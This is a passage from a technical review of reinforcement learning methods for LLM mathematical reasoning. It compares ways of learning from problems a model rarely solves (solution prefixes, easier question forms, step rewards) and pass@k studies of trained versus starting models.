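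One way to learn from an all-failure group is to penalize its attempts anyway. Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, do this with a method called RL-ZVP. It leaves mixed groups unchanged and gives each token in a silent group its own advantage, based on the entropy $H_t$ of the model's choice at that point:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} \alpha H_t & \text{if all attempts succeed} \\ -\alpha\,(\max_j H_j - H_t) & \text{if all attempts fail} \end{cases}$$

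The maximum is over the tokens of the same attempt, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In an all-failure group, the tokens where the model was most confident get the largest penalty, and the one where it was least confident gets none. This is meant to discourage the failed solution while keeping alternatives available at its decision points.

Models trained with RL-ZVP had higher average accuracy than those trained with GRPO when tested without help on six mathematics benchmarks. The gain was 2.84 points for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on MATH, and 5.15 points for Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on a harder set.

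But little of the gain can be traced to all-failure groups. Le and colleagues ran the smaller model with each part of the method switched off and tested it on three benchmarks:

| Silent groups used in training | Average accuracy | Average pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.79% | 66.41% |
| All-failure groups only | 47.25% | 66.70% |
| All-success groups only | 47.75% | 66.26% |
| Both | 49.90% | 69.77% |
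| Both, with the same advantage for every token | 46.88% | 66.05% |

All-failure groups alone added 0.46 points, which could easily be due to chance. Using both kinds added more than the two separate gains combined, but about 70% of that improvement came from one benchmark, AMC 2023, which has 40 problems. The result also depends on $\alpha$. It was 49.90% with $\alpha = 0.1$ but fell to 46.78% with 0.05 and 45.81% with 0.3, no better than GRPO.

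All-failure groups might matter more for the larger model, which at first solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch. Its accuracy dropped sharply early in training with GRPO but not with RL-ZVP. Le and colleagues did not test all-failure and all-success groups separately at this model size.

None of these results is about problems the model never solves. A model with a 5% success rate still often fails all eight attempts in a group, and the researchers measured benchmark scores rather than progress on unsolved training problems. Penalties can also be expected to help little on such problems, because they shift probability from the sampled failures to all other answers, most of which are also wrong. Suppose a model takes one wrong approach half the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time. Eliminating that approach would raise its success rate only to about 0.2%, if the other answers kept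 their relative probabilities.

Later comparisons leave this question open. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained only on silent groups and found that a different way of scoring tokens beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average, but it combined all-failure and all-success groups. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) added RL-ZVP to a GRPO recipe for two small Qwen3.5 models. The resulting recipe had higher benchmark averages on text and video tasks than two methods that train on a teacher's solutions, but lower averages on image tasks.

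### The opening of a solution

The main proposal in *POPE* is to give the model a solution prefix. For each hard problem, the method works as follows:

1. Take a correct solution written by a person or another source, and cut it at several evenly spaced points.
2. Ask the starting model to continue from each prefix, and keep the shortest one that leads to a success. If none does, use a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.
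3. Train on equal numbers of prefixed and original problems. With the prefixed ones comes an instruction to study the partial solution and complete it.
4. Test the model on the original problems, without prefixes.

The prefix is part of the question, so the model never trains to reproduce it directly. All the reinforced text is the model's own.

The researchers use the idea of stitching to explain how learning to finish a solution can help a model that can't start it. An unaided attempt has to find a promising intermediate point and then get from there to the answer. With a prefix, the model can practice the second part. After that, an unaided attempt only has to reach some point from which the model can already finish.

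Reasoning models make this easier because they often go back, restate the problem and check earlier steps. A prefixed attempt therefore includes some of the same reasoning as an unaided one. To test this explanation, the researchers changed the instruction to tell the model not to repeat or paraphrase any of the prefix. The model then did better on prefixed problems but worse on the original ones, as expected if the explanation is correct.

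That result may have another explanation. When the model restates the prefix in its own words and then succeeds, GRPO reinforces the restatement along with the rest of the answer, so the model is trained on the solution's content after all. The instruction against repetition would prevent this too. In one example, the normally trained model's unaided answer used ideas that also appeared in the prefixed attempts, which fits both explanations.

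The table gives results without prefixes. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose problems were not part of the training set.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 29.06% | 52.99% |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.55% | 32.89% | 31.04% | 63.79% |
| The same with prefixes | 15.50% | 42.53% | 37.81% | 67.49% |
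| GRPO on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.24% | 25.12% | 37.03% | 60.07% |
| The same with prefixes | 13.98% | 36.42% | 40.45% | 70.38% |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 24.50% | 48.09% |
| Imitating prefixes and successful completions | 5.14% | 24.50% | 30.08% | 50.91% |

When the model trained only on hard problems, plain GRPO alone produced 13.0 of the 14.9 points gained on pass@1 and 25.5 of the 35.1 gained on pass@16. Prefixes mainly helped the model solve additional problems. Their effect was much larger in the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, where plain training made little progress on the hard ones.

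The hard set is also the training set, so some of the improvement there could come from memorized answers. The higher HMMT scores are better evidence of general improvement.

Training the model to imitate full solutions lowered its HMMT scores and left its pass@1 on the hard set far below that of plain GRPO. Imitating a prefix followed by the model's own successful completion worked better but still fell short of GRPO, and running GRPO afterward hardly helped because imitation had made the model's answers too uniform. Similarly, fine-tuning small models on correct solutions failed to improve them on unlearnable problems. The prefixes in *POPE* do add information, but the model seems to benefit from it mostly by producing and reinforcing its own successes.

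### Keeping the success rate near one half

A prefix that gives a useful success rate at the start of training makes the problem too easy as the model improves. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the prefix length during training to keep the average success rate near 50%, where the average training signal is strongest if the advantage isn't divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

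The method starts by measuring how often the model succeeds with different prefix lengths. During training, it updates one shared length every ten steps. Let $\rho_t$ be the share of the solution that the model sees and $s_t$ the resulting success rate. The next length is

$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + (0.5 - s_t)\,\frac{\rho_t - \rho_{t-1}}{s_t - s_{t-1}}$$

This method draws a straight line through the last two measurements of success rate against prefix length and finds where it crosses 50%. If showing 40% of the solution gave a success rate of 42% and showing 44% gave 46%, the next prefix would be 48% of the solution. A limit on each change keeps noisy measurements from causing large jumps. Harder problems get slightly longer prefixes than easier ones, and all prefixes shrink to zero during the last fifth of training.

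Beliaev trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 6,800 hard mathematics problems with solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. Every method had the same training compute, except that the initial measurements for the adaptive method did not count toward it. Beliaev then tested the models without prefixes on 1,000 new problems of the same difficulty:

| Method | Pass@1 on new problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8% |
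| GRPO, groups of eight | 30.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 31.7% |
| Imitating solutions, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Fixed prefixes | 36.2% |
| Prefixes that shrink on a fixed schedule | 36.8% |
| Adaptive prefixes | 48.2% |

Training with adaptive prefixes also raised pass@16 on the new problems to 56.3%, compared with 32.8% for the starting model and 35.1% after GRPO. This is strong evidence of transfer because the model had not trained on these problems or seen any part of their solutions.

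Prefixed attempts leave the model less text to generate, so the adaptive method made about two passes through the data in the time GRPO made one. The extra passes do not seem to explain its better results, because plain GRPO still ended far behind when it ran for the same number of steps, using about twice the compute.

Some of the gain might come from more answers finishing within the token limit, since the adaptively trained model's unaided answers averaged 4,400 tokens, compared with 7,900 after GRPO.

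On training problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, the final model reached a pass@1 of about 17% and a pass@16 of about 22% without a prefix. These figures are hard to interpret because a model that fails a problem 16 times may still have a small chance of solving it, and Beliaev gives no comparable figure for plain GRPO. Memorization is possible, but less likely than in runs with many repeats, since training visited each problem only two or three times.

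The fixed and adaptive methods used the same reference solutions, so the 12-point difference between them probably comes from how often the model succeeded, although it may also have seen different amounts of each solution under the two methods. Lowering the target success rate from 50% to 12.5%, or an average of one success per group of eight, reduced the final score from 48.2% to 41.9%. The lower target still kept about two-thirds of the gain over GRPO, so even infrequent successes helped.

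The method also helped other models. Compared with GRPO, it raised pass@1 on the new problems from 19.6% to 41.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, from 54.9% to 64.1% for Qwen3-4B, and from 51.7% to 59.9% for Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Beliaev averaged the main results over three runs, but ran most of the variants only once, and the training code is not public.

### Easier versions of the same problem

For the hardest problems, it may be impossible to find a worked solution to split into parts. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final answer, which it uses to rewrite the question in easier forms. The model first chooses from four possible answers, then from ten, then sees a partly hidden answer such as "1_ _" for 101, and finally gets the original question. A problem moves to the next form when the model answers it correctly in at least half of a group of attempts. Even with multiple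 choice, the model must write out the full answer rather than a letter.

The researchers started with 37,500 of the hardest problems in the Big-Math collection and kept about 8,900 that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 64 attempts. GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 of these to be complete and answerable. For the main experiments, the researchers kept just the 958 problems on which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the recorded one. This probably also removed some sound but very difficult problems. Still, a large share of the problems a model "never solves" may be faulty, in which case no amount of training could help.

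They trained both the Qwen model and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on these 958 problems. On BigMath-Hard, a test made up of problems that the starting model had failed 64 times, the scores without any choices or hints were:

| Training | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO on the original questions | 6.37% | 0.0% |
| GRPO with hints the model wrote itself | 7.73% | 1.38% |
| GRPO with easier versions | 10.11% | 8.64% |

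Plain GRPO alone brought Qwen to more than half of its final score. The researchers suggest two explanations: Qwen models sometimes improve even with meaningless rewards, or a few chance successes had a large effect. The second is plausible because a model that fails 64 times may still have a success rate above zero. But plain GRPO also lowered Qwen's score on AIME 2024 from 46.92% to 31.87%, so whatever it learned from the hard problems did not carry over. Llama improved substantially only with the easier versions.

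The easier questions produce many successes, but a lot of them are lucky. The starting model got 33.8% of the four-choice questions right. If it either worked out the answer or guessed at random among the four, it worked out only about 12%, and about two-thirds of its successes were guesses. The more open forms leave less room for luck, which may help explain why they taught the model more. A model fine-tuned on successful solutions to a single form scored 11.1% on the original questions after training with four choices, 15.5% with ten and 18.9% with partly hidden answers.

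Chen, Prasad and colleagues also report that up to 18.9% of hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. The 18.9% figure matches the best fine-tuning result above, not the full method's result. It does not look typical, since fine-tuning on partly hidden answers scored only 4.32% for Qwen and 2.47% for Llama on BigMath-Hard. The earlier methods' figures are also not directly comparable if they come from different models and problems.

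Memorization is a particular risk here because the multiple-choice questions contain the correct answer. A model can learn to associate a question with its answer, such as "21", and repeat that answer when the choices are removed. New problems are a better test, and the gains on them were smaller. On OmniMATH-Hard, a set of olympiad problems, Qwen rose from 15.67% to 18.58% and Llama from 5.09% to 7.04%. Qwen's score rose on AIME 2024 but fell slightly on AIME 2025.

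On new problems, both models improved most on GPQA, a set of four-choice science questions. Qwen rose from 23.57% to 36.01% and Llama from 15.32% to 23.34%. Random guessing would give 25%, so both models started below chance and Llama remained below it. Much of this improvement may come from learning to handle multiple-choice questions.

The Llama results are evidence that adding a little information to a problem the model never solves can make it usable for training. They are weaker evidence about the effect of rare successes, because the easier versions of the problems made successes common.

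### A teacher's steps

A teacher's solution can also supply a reward for each step, so that the model can learn even if it never reaches the right answer. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each solution into numbered steps. The model sees the problem and the teacher's earlier steps, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. The reward measures how closely that step matches the teacher's text:

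$$R = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the total length of the matching passages and $T$ the combined length of the two steps. If the model writes 80 characters, the teacher's step has 100 and 60 of them match, the reward is 120/180, or 0.67. The model's private reasoning does not affect the reward, but an answer in the wrong format gets −1.

These rewards vary even when every attempt is wrong, so GRPO can still compare the attempts. But a correct step gets a low reward if it is worded differently or takes another route.

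Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They tested it without the teacher's steps on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6% |
| Imitating the teacher's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| RLVR | 24.5% |
| RLVR, starting partway through the solutions | 26.6% |
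| Step rewards | 27.6% |
| Step rewards, then RLVR | 28.3% |

The average includes two AIME tests of 30 questions each, scored on a single answer per question, so one more correct answer raises a test's score by 3.3 points. Scores averaged over 32 answers per question are steadier and show a smaller advantage. By that measure, the model trained with step rewards and then RLVR beat the one trained with RLVR alone by 0.1 points on AMC 2023, 2.2 on AIME 2024 and 1.2 on AIME 2025.

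The model averaged only 25.9% when Deng and colleagues compared its whole solution with the teacher's at once, so splitting the solution into steps helped. But when they kept groups whose rewards were nearly equal, the step-by-step version scored only 24.7%, about the same as the starting model. The method therefore seems to depend on large reward differences within groups, much as ordinary GRPO does.

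The approach also worked for repairing software, where RLVR is slow because each attempt has to run and pass tests. Training a 7-billion-parameter coding model on steps from 5,000 successful repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues it resolved from 3.2% to 8.6%. A model trained by imitation from the same starting point resolved 4.2%, but its training data was different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step rewards.

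These results provide little evidence about rare successes, because the step reward does not depend on the final answer. The benefit comes from the teacher's information, and it carried over to new problems, unlike the teacher's derivations in Yang's physics run, which helped only on the problems they were written for. Deng and colleagues did not report whether the model could now solve the training questions it had failed before. If step rewards had made many of those questions solvable, the later RLVR stage should have had far more successes to learn from, yet it added only 0.7 points to the average score.

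## Comparing trained models with their starting models

If training routinely amplified rare successes, trained models would often solve problems that their starting models almost never solve. Researchers can check this by sampling many attempts from both models. Most of these comparisons use benchmark problems that were not in the training set, so they test transfer to new problems and can't show whether a success on a training problem helped with that same problem.

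### Pass@k curves that cross

The dispute began in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

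*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the starting and trained models both solved about 61.5% of the problems. A trained model that loses its lead like this must have become less likely to solve some of the problems.

Lucky guesses account for some of the coverage at large $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked among them uniformly at random would give the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses may also help the starting model more, because its answers vary more. In 16 attempts per problem, Zhang and colleagues' starting model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, while the trained model gave 8.0.

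To see how much guessing mattered, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* examines the successful attempts on problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing alone therefore doesn't explain the successes on most of these problems, although the AIME sample is tiny.

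The same paper compares the trained model's pass@1 with the starting model's pass@256. If training made every rare success routine, the two numbers would be close. A large gap remained with all six training algorithms tested. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the gap is about 42 points, between 19.8% and 61.6%. Some of that gap comes from guessing, but on many new problems that the starting model solves occasionally, RLVR clearly doesn't make success routine.

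### What a coverage comparison can detect

A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts counts as covering it, but nobody would rely on that model to solve it. The claim about rare successes is that training can turn such a problem into one the model solves routinely, so the starting model's occasional successes do not count against the claim.

Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem to 50%. The table shows how the results on different measures would depend on the success rate before training.

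| Success rate before | Gain in pass@1 | Gain in pass@256 | Chance that the starting model fails eight times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.9 points | 77.4 points | 99% |
| 1% | 49 points | 7.6 points | 92% |
| 5% | 45 points | less than 0.1 points | 66% |
| 20% | 30 points | less than 0.1 points | 17% |

When the success rate on a problem rises from 1% to 50%, a rare success has become routine, yet pass@256 hardly changes. Flat coverage at large $k$ is therefore compatible with the claim. Falling coverage is stronger evidence against it, because the model has stopped finding some solutions it used to find occasionally.

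Pass@k also cannot show that the starting model is unable to solve a problem, since 256 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

Coverage also depends on how a model selects each token. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid that generates text with the starting model but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, which happens at about 4% of positions. The hybrid's pass@1 was 19.0%, close to the trained model's, but its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with the trained model's 61.4%. The trained model's tokens therefore helped even on problems it did not solve itself in 256 attempts. The researchers caution that this result does not prove that lost variety caused the trained model's lower coverage.

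### Longer training on more varied tasks

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite result in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They periodically replaced the reference copy used in the drift penalty with the current model, so the penalty did not keep pulling the model back to where it started.

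Coverage grew most on tasks where the starting model was weak. The starting model failed every attempt at some logic puzzles that the trained model often solved. Coverage stayed flat or fell on several mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, so the two sides of the dispute partly agree about mathematics.

Liu and colleagues changed both the length of training and the range of tasks, so their result does not show which mattered more. Longer training alone may not be enough. Across 16 released models with known training step counts, Yang found almost no correlation (0.13) between the number of steps and the number of previously unsolved problems the model learned to solve at least half the time. Most of those models trained mainly on mathematics, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of long training on unfamiliar puzzles.

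### Finishing, reliability and reach

Yang compared twenty released models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the seven models their developers had started from. All seven starting models already wrote long chains of reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times under several token limits, including the one used in its training.

An answer earns credit only if the model finishes it in time and gets it right. Let $f_0$ be the share of attempts the starting model finishes and $r_0$ the share of those that are right, with $f_1$ and $r_1$ the same shares for the trained model. Each model's pass@1 is the product of its two shares, and the change splits into

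$$f_1 r_1 - f_0 r_0 = (f_1 - f_0)\,r_1 + f_0\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

The first term is the gain from finishing more often, and the second is the gain from reliability. If training raises the finished share from 50% to 90% and the accuracy of finished answers from 60% to 70%, pass@1 rises from 30% to 63%. Finishing accounts for 28 of those 33 points and reliability for the other 5.

Yang then separates out a third part, reach, for problems on which one model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. Let $U_0$ be the set of such problems for the starting model and $U_1$ the set for the trained model. With $n$ problems in total,

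$$\text{reach} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{q \in U_0} \text{pass@1}_{\text{trained}}(q) - \sum_{q \in U_1} \text{pass@1}_{\text{starting}}(q)\Big)$$

The subtraction corrects for luck, because either model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. Yang calculates the finishing and reliability parts so that all three add up to the total change.

With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change in physics and mathematics scores. At the models' own training limits, the result depended on whether the starting model often ran out of tokens. On physics, the four trained models whose starting models often ran out gained an average of 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The other sixteen gained an average of 0.2 points from finishing and 3.2 from reliability. The gain from reach averaged 0.3 points across all twenty.

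ProRL v2, a continuation of the ProRL model to 3,000 steps, is an extreme case. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it finished 99% of its physics answers, compared with 45% for the starting model. Its score rose by 17.8 points, and all of the gain came from finishing more answers.

Raising the token limit gives starting models much of the same benefit as training. Yang looked at problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher than its starting model with a 4,000-token limit. At that limit, the trained models got 68% of attempts right and the starting models got 44%. With a 64,000-token limit, the starting models got 80% right.

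Other superficial changes can raise pass@1. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its use of the required answer format from 9% to 53% of attempts. The share of answers that were both right and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were right in any format changed much less. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, making the starting model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, produced 35% of the gain from training.

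Yang also examined where the reliability gains came from, using a random sample of 40 physics problems that the starting model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. A language model checked each problem for a decisive step that made the trained model's answer right. It found one in 26 cases, and in all 26 the step also appeared in some of the starting model's other attempts. In 17 of them, the starting model had also written the step in wrong attempts without carrying it through. Training seems to have made the model better at using steps it could already produce, but the starting model's successes on these problems were not rare.

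### How often a rare success became routine

Reach was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of Yang's four test sets: 300 physics problems, 671 harder or less selected physics problems, the MATH-500 benchmark and 276 recent competition problems. Yang interprets this as evidence that RLVR rarely adds new knowledge. It is also evidence that RLVR rarely turns rare successes into frequent ones on new problems. A problem whose success rate rose from 1% to 50% would usually count toward reach, because the starting model would fail all eight attempts 92% of the time. If such changes were common, reach would be much larger.

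In Yang's counts for the 300 physics problems and MATH-500, summed over the twenty pairs of models, there were 2,454 cases in which the starting model finished eight attempts at a problem and failed them all. The trained model solved the problem in at least half of its attempts in 57 of those cases, or 2.3%. The reverse happened in 18 of 2,676 cases, or 0.7%. The 2.3% is probably too high, because Yang examined 26 such cases and found that about three-fifths were differences in the form of the answer, such as grams instead of milligrams.

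These percentages are not the probability that a rare success becomes routine, because many of the 2,454 cases may involve problems the starting model could never solve. Some problems also appear several times, once for each pair of models. But the counts show that the change is uncommon on problems outside the training set.

The trained models keep a small advantage over their starting models after more sampling. On the 671 physics problems, Yang gave each model 24 more attempts at the problems that only the other model in its pair had solved. Across 19 pairs, the trained models again solved 162 problems that their starting models still failed, and the starting models again solved 70 that the trained models still failed. The net gain is 92 problems, or about five per pair.

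QuestA and KnowRL had the highest reach on this set, at 1.8 and 1.5 points. QuestA was trained with a solution prefix added to every problem, and KnowRL with hints added to most problems. Yang checked 19 cases in which one of these models succeeded in at least half of its attempts at a problem the starting model had failed eight times, and confirmed 13. These results fit the evidence that outside help can make hard problems useful for training. However, both models trained on the same unusually hard problems, so the choice of problems may explain the results.

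Yang's definition of reach may also be too strict. If the starting model never solves a problem but leaves even one attempt unfinished, a later gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Counting such problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach on physics from about zero to 6.7 points. When given 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved 44% of such problems gained by trained models with tight limits, but only 8% of those gained by the other trained models. For these other models, reach would stay below two points even if such problems were counted.

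The evidence has other limits. Physics makes up about 1% or less of the training data for nearly all the models with disclosed data, so a lack of transfer to physics is not surprising. But reach was equally small on competition mathematics, which is much closer to what the models had practiced. All the starting models had already learned to reason at length, and RLVR might add more to a model that has not. In Yang's controlled run, described earlier, performance also improved on rewarded training problems without clear transfer.

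### Selection effects in counts of newly solved problems

Yang checked 144 cases in which the starting model had finished all eight attempts at a physics problem but only the trained model had solved it. Yang confirmed just five (3.5%).

Of these cases, 121 came from four starting models with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Given 56 more attempts at each problem, the starting models solved 87 of the 121. For the remaining 34, Yang generated new answers from both models. The trained model no longer had an advantage in 22 cases, the answers differed only in form in nine, and the trained model had a real advantage in three. The other 23 cases came from using the models' training token limits, and reading the answers left two real advantages.

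The 3.5% is based on a stricter standard than the claim about rare successes. If a starting model fails eight times and then succeeds in some of 56 further attempts, Yang concludes that the trained model has not learned anything new. But the same results would appear if training had made a rare success routine. In 12 of the 87 cases, the trained model solved the problem in at least four of its eight attempts, so up to 12 of the 121 cases could be examples of this. The other 75 cases are weaker evidence because the trained model solved those problems only one to three times in eight.

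Du and colleagues instead selected 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterward when it answered each problem once, always picking its most probable token. They then sampled 64 attempts at each problem from the starting model, which solved all 29 at least once.

This shows that training had not made impossible problems solvable, but it does not show that training amplified rare successes, because the starting model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average. The starting model solved 60% of them within four attempts, so one wrong answer is very weak evidence that a problem is hard for a model.

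Selecting problems by their results can also make a model look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per AIME problem from their hybrid and both original models. The hybrid solved eight problems at least once that both original models failed every time. It succeeded in 12 of its 128 attempts at these eight problems (9.4%), but its success rate on them fell to 3.6% when the researchers sampled 256 attempts per problem.

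The first figure was too high because the researchers had kept only problems with at least one success. If every problem has a true success rate $p$, the expected rate among problems solved at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$\frac{p}{1 - (1-p)^n}$$

With $p = 3.6\%$ and $n = 16$, this gives 8.1%, so selection explains most of the difference. The original models' counts of zero are biased in the opposite direction, since a single success by either model would have removed the problem from the list. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not treat the eight problems as evidence that the hybrid can solve problems the trained model cannot.

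Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing problems with one set of attempts and measuring success rates with another. Yang compared token limits this way, using four attempts to select the problems and the other four to score them. It also helps to count both newly solved and newly lost problems, because chance alone will make some of each appear.

### Formal specifications, where coverage grew

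The clearest recent evidence of wider coverage comes from a different kind of task, turning programming problems into formal specifications. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, trained models to do this in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A specification defines what counts as a correct result, but not how to compute it. For sorting a list, it would require the output to be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input.

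The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 19,500 examples to produce the starting model. They then trained it with 208 steps of reinforcement learning on other problems and tested both models on 300 new ones. With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 85.7% and the trained model solved 96.3%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, the starting model solved one that the trained model did not, and both failed on ten.

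At least some of the 33 problems became much easier. The trained model solved 88.2% of the test set within eight attempts, or about 265 problems on average. The starting model could also solve only 256 of the problems the trained model solved, so the trained model must typically have solved at least eight of the 33 within eight attempts. The starting model had failed all 256 of its attempts at each of these problems. This is what the claim predicts when learning transfers to new problems.

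The gap might narrow with more attempts. Doubling the attempts from 64 to 128 raised the starting model's score by 4.3 points, and doubling them again added 2.7. If each further doubling added about two-thirds as much as the last, the starting model would level off near 91%. This is an extrapolation, but the trained model's lead is large enough that the starting model may never overtake it.

Several differences from mathematics could explain the result. One is that all specifications require some of the same skills, such as writing valid Lean code, which the models often failed to do. In the first 40 training steps, 49.0% of attempts did not compile, compared with 15.5% in the last 40. Learning to write valid code on one problem helps with nearly all the others, much as learning a single step does in Huang and colleagues' theory. Competition problems may each need a different idea, so solving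 one would help less with the rest.

Lucky guesses are also less likely, because a specification has to compile, pass a series of tests and satisfy language-model judges, whereas a mathematics answer may be a single small number. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. Successes in training were therefore more likely to reflect the intended skill, and the starting model was less likely to increase its coverage by guessing.

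The starting model also had a pass@1 of only 18.7%, which fits *ProRL*'s finding that coverage grows most on tasks where the starting model is weak. Part of this weakness may have come from fine-tuning. The model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 84.1% to 31.0% after fine-tuning and recovered to 69.3% after reinforcement learning. Some of the extra coverage on specifications could likewise be ability that fine-tuning had suppressed and reinforcement learning restored. Testing the original Qwen model with 256 attempts would not settle this, because that model could hardly use the required format.

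The model could also learn from attempts that fell short of complete success, because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit for intermediate stages, such as code that compiled but failed its tests. During training, 37% of the groups for specification writing contained no complete success. An all-or-nothing reward would have given no signal for these groups, but partial credit gave a usable signal for 88% of them. Up to 40% of each training batch also consisted of repair tasks, in which the model corrected its own failed attempts using error messages or comments from the judges. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can greatly widen coverage on new problems, but not how much of the gain came from amplifying rare successes.
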